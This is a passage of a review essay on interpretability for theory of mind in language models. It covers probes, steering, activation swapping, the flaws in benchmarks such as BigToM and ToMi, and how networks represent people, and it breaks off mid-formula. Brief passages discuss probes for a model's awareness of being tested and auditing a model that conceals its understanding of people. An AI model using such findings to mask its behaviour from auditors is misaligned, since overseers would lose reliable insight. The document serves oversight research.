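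Models trained to reason step by step before answering do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude, on a new story for each of Ullman's principles, in case the originals were in the models' training data. All of them gave the right answer when the character learned of the move from someone else. But they all failed when the container was transparent or the object was placed on it instead of in it, except that GPT-5 got half marks on transparency. Claude's reasoning on one of these items described it as "a classic false belief task" and then gave the classic answer, which was wrong. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models cannot picture the scene. A simpler explanation is that they recognised a familiar puzzle and overlooked the change. The experiment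 had only one story per alteration, so it can't show which explanation is right.

De Haan and colleagues also collected benchmark results for 14 models, which include a clearer sign of pattern matching. On a paraphrased version of ToMi, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones, as if it treated every story as containing a mistaken character. All 14 models scored between 94% and 99% on a corrected BigToM, so that benchmark now does little to distinguish them.

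Models can also take shortcuts when they reason. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes models that often start from the answer options and look for a justification, without first deducing what the character believes. A network could do something similar in a probing experiment, because it reads the statement after the story and can check the statement against the text.

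### Flaws in other datasets

The problem is common in tests of theory of mind. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, used a language model to propose simple rules that might solve a dataset, turned each rule into a program and ran it on held-out questions. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the right answer. Four of the eight datasets failed this audit.

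The most flawed dataset was Hi-ToM, which contains nested questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A rule that answers with the beans' location when Nathan left, ignoring Emma and Jack, scored 95% overall and 99% on the most deeply nested questions. When Zhong and colleagues trained a small model on ExploreToM, another flawed dataset, its accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 49.5% to 96.4%. Its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to 32.5%, so the model had learned something about ExploreToM but very little about beliefs.

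BigToM was not among the eight, but ToMi was, and it failed. That weakens one of the better results for Mistral, the strong correlation between each head's performance on BigToM and on ToMi. A head that follows word order and negation could do well on both. Belief gives probes their sharpest contrast, but Zhong and colleagues also found that questions about beliefs were much more prone to shortcuts than questions about intentions, because a model can often answer them just by tracking where things are.

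Probes for other concepts have the same weakness. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. The usual test set has 400 prompts. Its "test" examples are artificial multiple-choice questions, and its "ordinary use" examples are real requests from users. A classifier given only word counts separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for tests and "write" for real requests. A probe that detected multiple-choice formatting would therefore look like an excellent detector of evaluation awareness. Noël concludes that a high score on this set is weak evidence that models are aware of being tested, not that they are unaware of it.

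A probe can also mix the right concept with the wrong one. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives the example of a probe that computes T + 0.5N, where T is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and N is defined the same way for an irrelevant attribute. The probe scores 1 or 1.5 when the concept is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent. It ranks every positive above every negative, so its AUROC is a perfect 1, even though the irrelevant attribute adds 0.5 to the score whenever it is present.

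Klein then looked for such mixtures in real probes. Some of them were trained to distinguish surgeons from nurses in short biographies, using data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. Dozens of probes on one model had statistically equivalent, almost perfect AUROCs. But when Klein changed only the person's gender, the scores moved by 9% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses for some probes and by 42% for others. Training on data with no link between gender and occupation removed most of the effect. Doing the same for BigToM would require altered stories in the training set as well as the test set, since the original stories contain almost no cases where the combined word cue and the belief disagree.

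### What each control rules out

Hewitt and Liang use a control task to measure selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task's random labels. Low selectivity indicates that the probe has enough capacity to memorise labels.

Bortoletto and colleagues used their shuffled labels in the same way, and concluded from the chance-level scores that the original probes were not fitting spurious patterns. That conclusion is too strong, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and word cues as thoroughly as the link between labels and beliefs. A probe that relied entirely on the two-cue rule would score 100% on the real labels and 50% on the shuffled ones, the highest selectivity possible. Their other check, reducing the activations to a few principal components, cannot rule out word cues either, because a cue may also need only a few components.

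Shuffled labels are more useful for finding out what a meaningless probe would score. Published scores for evaluation awareness come from the best of a model's layers, and even a useless direction will do fairly well at one layer out of thirty. When Noël randomly flipped the labels used to build the direction, the results reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, so in some cases a direction with no information about testing did better than the one meant to detect it.

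A word-embedding baseline trains the probe on the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, usually averaged over the whole text. If it does as well as a probe on the middle layers, the words alone are enough to explain that probe's accuracy. This baseline would probably have revealed the multiple-choice problem. On BigToM's protagonist label, however, it would score near 50%, because averaging discards word order and a linear probe can't combine the two cues. That score would be falsely reassuring, since a simple rule scores 100% on stories like Noor's. A better baseline would include the product of the two cues, which equals the protagonist label when each cue is coded as +1 or −1.

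Comparing against an untrained network is no better at detecting the two-cue rule. Any network trained on text learns to handle negation and word order, so outperforming an untrained network doesn't show that it has learned about minds.

A probe can also score well by memorising facts about Noor's pitcher if some of the 25 variants of her story are in the training set and others are in the test set. Splitting by template prevents this by keeping all 25 in the same set, but no split removes a cue that works in all 200 templates. In Noël's test set, where only five of the 400 prompts were repeats, keeping repeats together changed the word-count classifier's AUROC only from 0.994 to 0.993. The effect could be much larger in BigToM, where every story has near-copies.

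Paraphrase transfer tests for word cues by training the probe on one wording, such as "does not see", and testing it on another, such as "is in the stockroom". Noël's results show why one wording isn't enough. Directions built from the same pair of prompts but different questions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while directions built from different prompts for the same concept averaged only 0.37. But a probe that passes with several wordings may still rely on something they share, so the altered stories should also change how the character learns the fact, as the testimony example does.

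### A design that blocks recency and copying

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, tried to remove the shortcuts before running any experiments. In their basic story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol "sees Anna but not Ben". The model has to complete a sentence about which colour Carol thinks the cup is. The painters' order is random and independent of which one Carol sees, so repeating the last colour is right only half the time.

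The researchers also report the order gap, which is the difference in accuracy between stories where the painter whom Carol sees goes last and stories where that painter goes first. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, scored 87% but had an order gap of 28 points. If the two orders were equally common, it was right almost every time when the correct colour came last but only about 73% of the time when it came first. The three models with seven billion parameters solved the task in either order.

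Having two colours in every story also stops a model from succeeding by copying the only colour available. Steele and colleagues demonstrated this with a harder task, in which Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A three-billion-parameter model scored 0.28, below the 0.50 expected from choosing randomly between the two colours, because it tended to answer with the true colour. The same model scored 0.94 on a version with only one colour, so a researcher who had used only that version would have concluded that the model could follow beliefs about beliefs.

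The design still allows a shortcut in which the model finds the name after "sees" and answers with the colour that person used. This is closer to real reasoning about Carol than copying the last colour, but the same steps would also work if Carol were a camera that was on while Anna painted and off while Ben did. Comparing a probe's results for Carol and for the camera would show whether it had found something specific to minds.

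Steele and colleagues also trained a probe that passed the standard controls but may have detected only wording. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stories stating what colour Anna believes a cup to be and what colour it is in reality, then trained a linear probe on the activations at the colour words to tell the two kinds of clause apart. With the data split by group, the probe was 100% accurate in every layer from 1 to 28, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. But one clause contains "believes" and the other "in reality", and a detector of those words would also be perfectly accurate from the first layer. The researchers treat the result only as evidence that the information is present at the colour words, and they used interventions to locate the model's choice between belief and reality elsewhere.

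## Testing whether decoded beliefs drive the model's answers

A probe can find a belief that the network never uses, so researchers also intervene on the activations to see whether the belief affects the answers. The simplest intervention is steering, which Zhu and colleagues applied to the same kind of attention heads that they had probed for Noor's beliefs.

### Steering towards a character's belief

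They ranked the heads by probe accuracy, kept the best K, and changed the output of each one every time the model produced a token. For one layer, the calculation is

x_new = x + Σ_h Q_h (Att_h(P_h x) + α σ_h θ_h)

where x is the residual stream entering the layer and the sum runs over its heads. P_h compresses the stream into the smaller vector that head h works on, Att_h moves information between tokens, and Q_h converts the result back to the size of the stream. Without the last term, this is an ordinary attention layer. In the last term, θ_h is the steering direction, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is the strength. Setting α to 10 therefore pushes the head ten standard deviations along the direction. Zhu and colleagues chose K and α by grid search.

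They compared four directions, one of them random. The protagonist direction, taken from the probe for what the protagonist believes, raises that probe's estimate that she believes the statement. The reversed oracle direction lowers the oracle probe's estimate that the statement is true. The combined direction, taken from the four-way probe, raises the score for "the protagonist believes it and it is false". The table gives accuracy on questions about what the protagonist believes. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

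| Direction added | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Reversed oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Combined | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

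Steering Mistral along the combined direction doubled its accuracy on false-belief stories but lowered its accuracy on true-belief stories by ten points. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of that drop to answers in an unusable format, which became more common as the steering got stronger. Steering along the random direction changed no figure by more than three points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the combined direction improves the models' theory of mind overall.

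The DeepSeek figures make that hard to accept for both models. DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy rose by 27 points, but the share of stories with both answers right rose by only one point, and the random direction did slightly better. The "both" column matters because a model could improve on false-belief stories by naming the out-of-date fact every time, whether or not Noor saw the swap. Subtracting it from each of the other two columns shows how often this happened.

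| Which versions of the story the model got right | Mistral, unsteered | Mistral, steered | DeepSeek, unsteered | DeepSeek, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 31% | 58% | 37% | 38% |
| True-belief only (it names the current fact both times) | 64% | 27% | 36% | 25% |
| False-belief only (it names the out-of-date fact both times) | 2% | 8% | 10% | 36% |
| Neither | 3% | 7% | 17% | 1% |

Steering mainly changed DeepSeek's bias. Its answers did not depend on what the character saw in 61% of stories, up from 46% before steering, and they now leaned towards the out-of-date fact. The only real improvement was that it almost stopped getting both versions wrong. By contrast, Mistral's answers depended correctly on what the character saw in nearly twice as many stories as before.

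Even so, the steering can't have given Mistral information about whether Noor saw the swap, because the added term is the same for every story. That information must already have been in the network, but a strong tendency to answer with the facts kept it from affecting the answer. Steering weakened that tendency. So steering did shift a bias in Mistral, and this revealed an ability that its ordinary answers had mostly hidden.

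An auditor could use steering in the same way. A science-only model that fails false-belief questions might pass them after a constant push, which could not itself supply the knowledge because it is the same for every question. The score in the "both" column matters most, since a push that merely changed which answer the model tends to give would not raise it.

The gains were smaller on the other tasks. When Mistral had to infer a belief from behaviour, the combined direction for that task raised false-belief accuracy from 22% to 44% but cut true-belief accuracy by more, from 91% to 61%. Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction from the belief questions to questions about what the character will do next. This raised the share of stories with both answers right from 26% to 33% for Mistral and from 31% to 37% for DeepSeek. These gains are modest, but they are better evidence of a shared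 representation than the similarity between probe directions, because the direction changed answers on a task it was not trained for.

Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler method called contrastive activation addition, which trains no probe. They took pairs of examples, one showing the wanted behaviour and one showing the opposite, and averaged the difference between their activations in the residual stream:

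v = average of (activation on the positive example − activation on the negative example)

Adding v during a run then pushes the model towards the wanted behaviour. The method doesn't need a search for the right attention heads, and Bortoletto and colleagues report significant improvements across theory-of-mind tasks. They describe this as strengthening the model's representation of beliefs. But as with Mistral, the vector is the same for every story, so it can change how much the model relies on a belief the model has already worked out, but it can't work out the belief itself.

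A single random direction is a weak control for either method. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a study of how models keep fictional and hypothetical facts apart from real ones, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that single random draws were unreliable. They therefore compared their steering vector with 20 random directions of the same length, tuning the strength of each one separately.

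### Readable directions that do nothing

The oddest steering result is that adding the protagonist direction, which best predicts what Noor believes, slightly lowered Mistral's false-belief accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network's much stronger signal for the facts overwhelmed this direction.

Probe directions often fail to influence the model's answers. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training, using tasks that were not about beliefs. After 1,000 training steps, probes identified the target variable in every model with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the probe's direction did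 no better or worse than the random ones. It made the answers worse in four early cases and improved them in one.

Despite the failed steering, the 12-billion-parameter model must have used information about the variable, because by the end of training its own answer scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.909. Steering probably failed because the direction that best predicts a variable often differs from the one through which the variable affects the output. A probe may combine several correlated signals, and later layers may respond to only some of them. Xun also steered at a single site along a single direction, which is about the weakest intervention available, so more elaborate ones might have succeeded. Failed steering is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

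Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe's direction to see which parts of it mattered to the model's answers. The probe used the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer wrongly, to predict whether a factual statement was true. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to it. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

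They then removed features from the activations. Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they ranked the features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed, but the shared features still changed more answers than the probe-only features (12.2% against 8.5%). The probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than the shared features did. An auditor who suppressed the features a probe relies on most might therefore eliminate the probe's signal while leaving the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

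### Swapping activations between stories

Steering shows that pushing a network's activations in some direction changes its answer, but it doesn't reveal the steps by which the network reaches that answer. Interchange interventions can. A researcher writes down a hypothetical procedure, works out what it would answer if one of its intermediate results came from a different story, and then checks whether the network gives the same answer when the corresponding activations are replaced with those from that story.

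Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. Unless the story states that one character can see the other, neither knows what the other did, so the right answer about the other's container is "unknown".

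They found that the model repeatedly uses a procedure they call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom. The attendant pins a number to a coat and gives the owner a matching ticket, which is later used to find the coat. Similarly, the model copies a piece of identifying information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to some content on an earlier token. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the model needs the content, an attention head at the later token matches the pointer to the address and fetches the content.

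The numbers on the tickets are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, object or drink came first or second in the story. Bob, the jar and beer are all "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee are all "second". The model answers a question about Carla's cup in two lookbacks.

1. The binding lookback finds out which drink is relevant. While processing the story, the model copies the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their IDs as a pointer and retrieves "second drink".
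2. The answer lookback finds the word itself. The model uses "second drink" as a pointer and retrieves "coffee".

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They paired the original story with one that introduces Carla first and has new drinks, so that the answer about her cup is "tea". They then replaced the activation at the final token of the original run with the one from the second story. If that activation already contained the word, the model should answer "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer". The model answered "tea" when they replaced the activation after layer 56, and "beer" when they replaced it between layers 34 and 52. It is hard to think of a shallow explanation for "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories.

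Similar swaps at other tokens located the remaining steps.

| Layers of Llama-3-70B | What the activations contain |
|---|---|
| 10–23 | The sentence about who can see whom holds a visibility ID |
| 20–34 | The words for characters and objects hold their own ordering IDs |
| 24–31 | The visibility lookback takes place |
| 33–38 | The words for drinks hold the address (character and object) and their own ordering IDs |
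| 34–52 | The final token holds the ordering ID of the right drink |
| 52–56 | The answer lookback fetches the word |
| After 56 | The final token holds the word |

The visibility lookback handles stories which state that, for example, Bob can observe Carla's actions. The model attaches an ID to that sentence and later uses it to fetch information about Carla when answering a question about Bob. To test this, Prakash and colleagues took activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla and put them into one in which he can't. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activations of only the visibility sentence or only the later tokens had no effect. Replacing both changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink that would be correct if Bob could see Carla. This is expected if the ID at the later tokens has to match the one at the visibility sentence. It is less certain exactly what the lookback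 fetches, because the stories have only two characters, too few to distinguish several possibilities.

Prakash and colleagues ran the experiments on 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, and they report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM. The experiments show that the model works out who knows what by a systematic procedure and uses the result, which is much more than a probe can show. But very little of this procedure is specific to minds. Ordering IDs record positions in a text, and a model would need the same lookups to report which valve an engineer had connected to which tank. Even the visibility lookback could work for a camera pointed at Carla.

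The method is also less useful in an audit, because researchers can only check whether a swap changes an answer as predicted if the model gives sensible answers to begin with. If a system were concealing its understanding of people, an auditor would have no correct answers to start from, unless steering or a similar technique could first elicit them.

### One slot for the value and a switch for the viewpoint

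Steele and colleagues asked where a network separates what a character believes from what is true. Their main test story is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

They used distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of an activation that controls the model's answer. The method keeps the network fixed and learns a small set of directions, called a subspace. It trains these directions so that copying the activation's component along them from another story should change the model's answer to that story's answer. For instance, if the other story says Anna believes the cup is red, a model that would have answered "blue" should answer "red" after the copy.

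At the tokens that hold the colours, a subspace trained only on questions about belief also controlled the answers to questions about reality. Its effect was 89% to 95% as strong as on belief questions, while random subspaces had very little effect. Transfer from reality to belief questions was similar, with a low of 85% in OLMo-2-7B. Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot because it stores a colour without marking whose view the colour belongs to.

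The slot also works when the model has to infer a belief. Some stories state Anna's belief directly, and in others she sees one character paint the cup but misses a later change. In base models, a subspace trained on one kind of story controlled beliefs in the other kind at 74% to 97% of full strength. Changing which painter Anna saw reversed the inferred belief in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B. When the story stated her belief, adding a sentence about what she saw did not change it.

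The distinction between belief and reality appeared at the end of the question. Given only "The cup is", the models usually answer with the true colour, red. Steele and colleagues took part of the activation from a separate text that states somebody's belief about another object, such as a green hat, and copied it into the final token. If the copied part held a colour, the answer should be "green". If it held an instruction to answer from the believer's viewpoint, the answer should be "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is. The answer switched to "blue" every time. Copying from a statement about reality had the opposite effect. They call this second subspace a router, and they found separate routers for belief and reality.

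Their linear probe perfectly separated belief clauses from reality clauses at the colour tokens. But the subspace that controls the answer at those tokens doesn't distinguish belief from reality. A researcher who trusted the probe would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place, even if the probe had detected Anna's viewpoint and not just the wording of each clause.

The results come from short templates about colours, though the value slot also worked with materials. One of the router's secondary controls failed in the Qwen models, which the researchers attribute to slightly unnatural activations produced by the copying. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

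In their companion study, Steele and colleagues found that the same machinery handles other contexts besides belief. They tested models of about three billion parameters on sentences that set up a context other than the real present, such as "In the painting, the cup is green", "Yesterday the cup was green" or "If things were different, the cup would be green". A router trained on one kind of context controlled the others at 71% to 89% of full strength, and belief did not stand apart from the rest.

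This creates a serious problem for audits. A model trained only on physics would have to keep the temperature in a simulation separate from the temperature in the laboratory, and would probably develop a router to do so. That router might well handle a sentence about what Anna believes, too. An auditor could then decode the belief and show by intervention that the model uses it, but have found only a way of keeping two sets of facts separate. An intervention can show that the network uses a representation, but not that the representation is as specific as its label.

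The companion study also found that the value a model reports can be separate from the value it reasons with. In one task, a rule assigns an object to a recipient based on the object's colour. Intervening on a subspace trained to control the model's conclusion about the recipient changed that conclusion largely independently of the colour the model reported. So an auditor who intervened only on answers to "what does Anna think?" might miss the representation the model would use to plan around Anna's beliefs.

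### Heads that carry stated beliefs

Another approach is to switch off parts of the network and see which abilities disappear. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that designs and runs its own interpretability experiments. One of its results concerns what they call belief heads in Pythia-1B. In one example of the task, the model reads that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. Some questions are about where the final is, and others are about where James believes it is.

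The system ranked attention heads by how much performance on each question type depended on their weights, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy on what James believes | Accuracy on the facts, despite James |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| Head 1 in layer 4 | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% |

The model's general ability to predict text barely changed in either case, and switching off random heads had little effect. The system also tracked the heads during training. The ability to report James's belief appeared within the first 2,000 steps, while the ability to state the facts regardless of what James believed developed later and more gradually. In each case, switching off the relevant heads did more damage as the ability grew.

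These results support a narrower claim than the theory of how models represent belief that Wang and colleagues draw from them, because the text always states what James believes. The model only has to repeat "Los Angeles", so the head in layer 4 could copy a place name from the text, while the three later heads recall the name learned in training. That would also explain why the model scored perfectly on James's beliefs with the later heads switched off, since no recalled name competed with the copied one. Showing that the first head handles beliefs would require stories in which the model has to infer the belief, like those Steele and colleagues used.

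*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) located larger groups of units that respond to theory-of-mind tasks and switched them off. This impaired entity tracking (following the state of objects in a text) about as much as theory of mind. Other tasks were impaired less consistently. The results suggest that theory of mind in these models may rely on entity tracking, which fits the evidence from ordering IDs and the shared router.

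Switching parts off can give misleading results. In some networks, when one component stops working, others that are normally inactive take over. A network could therefore keep an ability after losing the part that normally provides it, which could make an important head seem unimportant.

### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

The opposite error is also possible: an intervention can change the answer through directions the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens. To copy one direction v from story A into story B, a researcher computes

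patched activation of B = activation of B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B measure how far each story's activation extends along v.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 for story A and −1 for story B, but no later layer responds to it. The second is 0 for every story, but setting it to 1 would make the network give A's answer. A researcher patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Story A's activation is (1, 0) and story B's is (−1, 0), so their projections onto v differ by p_A − p_B = √2, and the patch adds (1, 1) to story B's activation. This gives (0, 1), and the network gives A's answer because the second number is now 1. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network normally uses v to tell the stories apart, when the patch has opened a pathway that the network never uses.

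Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model. In a task about who received an object, a direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to encode the order of the names, even though earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to exist in many feed-forward layers and think the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it would include some intuitive and correct explanations. They agree that the examples are useful, but attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. For an auditor, the arithmetic matters more than this dispute because it shows that a successful swap is not enough by itself.

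*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection. Before swapping activations, researchers have to choose how to translate them into the variables of their hypothetical procedure. Distributed alignment search uses a linear translation. The paper proves that with no limit on the translation, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any procedure that solves its task. As with overpowered probes, a complex enough translation can compute the procedure's variables itself if the activations preserve everything about the input.

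They showed this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With a complex translation, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time on the same kind of task about who received an object. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model had been trained. An auditor therefore faces the same choice as with probes, between a linear method that may miss a concept and a more flexible one that may find it in any network.

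Steele and colleagues responded to both objections by keeping the translation linear and removing the router from ordinary runs, with nothing copied in from other stories. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 0.956 to 0.000 on questions about belief and from 1.000 to 0.022 on questions about reality. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.60 to 0.00 on belief and from 0.77 to 0.02 on reality. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. They conclude that the models use the router in normal operation.

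This is strong evidence that the subspace is special, but it doesn't fully answer Makelov and colleagues' objection, because an illusory direction could also pass this test. In the example with two numbers, removing the diagonal direction from story B turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5). The second number is no longer 0, so the removal activates the unused pathway and pushes story B towards story A's answer. A sharper test would swap only the part of the direction that later layers respond to. In the example, that part is the second number, which is the same in both stories, so the swap would change nothing and show that the direction is illusory. The case for the router rests more on its position in the residual stream, where the problem is less likely, and on the fact that it changed the viewpoint without ever carrying over the other story's colour.

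### What would count as a belief

Even a representation that passes all of these tests might not count as a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for identifying a model's own beliefs, meaning what it takes to be true, rather than the beliefs it attributes to characters.

- Accuracy: the representation generally matches the truth on subjects the model can be expected to know about.
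- Coherence: its contents fit together. For example, a model that gives a statement a probability of 0.9 should give its negation 0.1.
- Uniformity: the same representation works across subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- Use: the model's behaviour depends on it.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. A careful liar's story can be perfectly coherent, for instance. Uniformity comes in degrees and is the most useful criterion for monitoring, because a uniform representation found on one subject could be used to read the model's beliefs about others. Without uniformity, a model might still have beliefs in some sense, but there would be no single place to look for them. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require uniformity, and that some don't involve internal representations at all.

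The criteria also adapt well to beliefs about other people. Accuracy would mean matching what Noor believes, and coherence would rule out a probe that has her believing both that the pitcher holds only oat milk and that it holds only almond milk. The evidence is strongest for use, since steering, swapping and removal all changed the models' answers. Uniformity would require the same direction to work whether Noor saw the swap, heard about it or worked it out for herself. The transfer between Zhu and colleagues' tasks is some evidence of uniformity, but a probe whose accuracy falls when "in the end" is added to the prompt is far from uniform.

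Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to models' own beliefs, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probe directions reliably changed their behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging. They conclude that language models can hold beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which roughly defines a belief by its role in producing behaviour. For uniformity, they found that probes trained on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. A probe trained on one narrow set of stories may therefore miss a representation that a more varied training set would have found.

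## How networks represent individual people

The story contains everything a model needs to know about Noor, but networks trained on ordinary data also hold information about real people. This information takes three forms, which an auditor should test separately. A network may represent the general category of a person, as opposed to a table. It may represent a particular individual, such as Barack Obama. It may also build a profile of whoever is writing to it, for example by estimating their age from how they phrase a question. A network can have one of these without the others. For instance, a car's pedestrian detector represents the category but can't tell one pedestrian from another.

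### The category of a person

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) gave early evidence that networks can learn to detect faces without labels. The researchers trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, rewarding it only for reconstructing each image while keeping few of its units active. They then measured how well each unit separated 13,026 photographs of faces from about 24,000 other images. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for calling every image "not a face". It still responded to faces that the researchers had moved, resized or rotated. Other units responded to cats' faces and to human bodies.

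They also trained the network on images without faces, using a face detector to remove every training image that contained one. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below the 74% from the best of 100,000 simple filters, so the network effectively no longer had a face unit. But 72.5% is still nearly eight points above guessing, and an auditor who compared it only with guessing might conclude that the network had learned about faces anyway. Some of the gap above guessing probably comes from selection, since the researchers picked the best of many units, and the best of 20 cut-offs for each, on the same images they used for scoring.

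The control also doesn't show that the second network had learned nothing about people. Removing faces leaves many images of hands, clothes and people seen from behind, and the researchers report only how well the network's units detected faces.

### Neurons for particular people

The idea that a single cell might represent a single person began in neuroscience as speculation about "grandmother cells". In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from electrodes implanted in patients with epilepsy. Some neurons each responded to one person, such as Halle Berry, in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes further recordings that Quiroga and colleagues published in 2009, which also tested spoken names. One neuron responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. Another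 responded in the same way to Saddam Hussein.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found similar neurons in CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. A neuron here is a single unit of the network, whose activation is one number. One CLIP neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and images of the word "spider". For comparison, they identified a person detector in an older image classifier. It responds to photographs of faces, whoever they show, but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

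The most closely studied neuron responds to Donald Trump, the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model. They labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it most strongly, more than 30 standard deviations above zero, were related to Trump. It also responded, more weakly, to associates of his such as Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues therefore describe a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

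Human neurons have similar associations. The Oprah Winfrey neuron also responded a little to Whoopi Goldberg. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. CLIP has no neuron for Aniston, but it has one for *Friends* that responds to her. The resemblance is suggestive, but researchers can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, so they know much less about what else a human neuron responds to than they do for a CLIP neuron.

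For an auditor, a Trump neuron would be very strong evidence about the training data, because a network could not learn from physics alone that Mike Pence worked with Donald Trump. The absence of such a neuron is much weaker evidence, because CLIP represents most of the people it recognises through combinations of neurons. OpenAI noticed the same problem with places. CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. An auditor who inspected neurons one at a time would miss most of the information CLIP has about individuals, while a linear probe might find it because it can combine neurons.

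### What a language model recalls about a name

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether language models' activations contain information about when people died. They ran the names of 37,539 historical figures, from Cleopatra to Carl Sagan, through Llama-2, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes on these activations to predict the year of death.

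Because a year is a number and not a category, they scored the probes with R², which is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average year)

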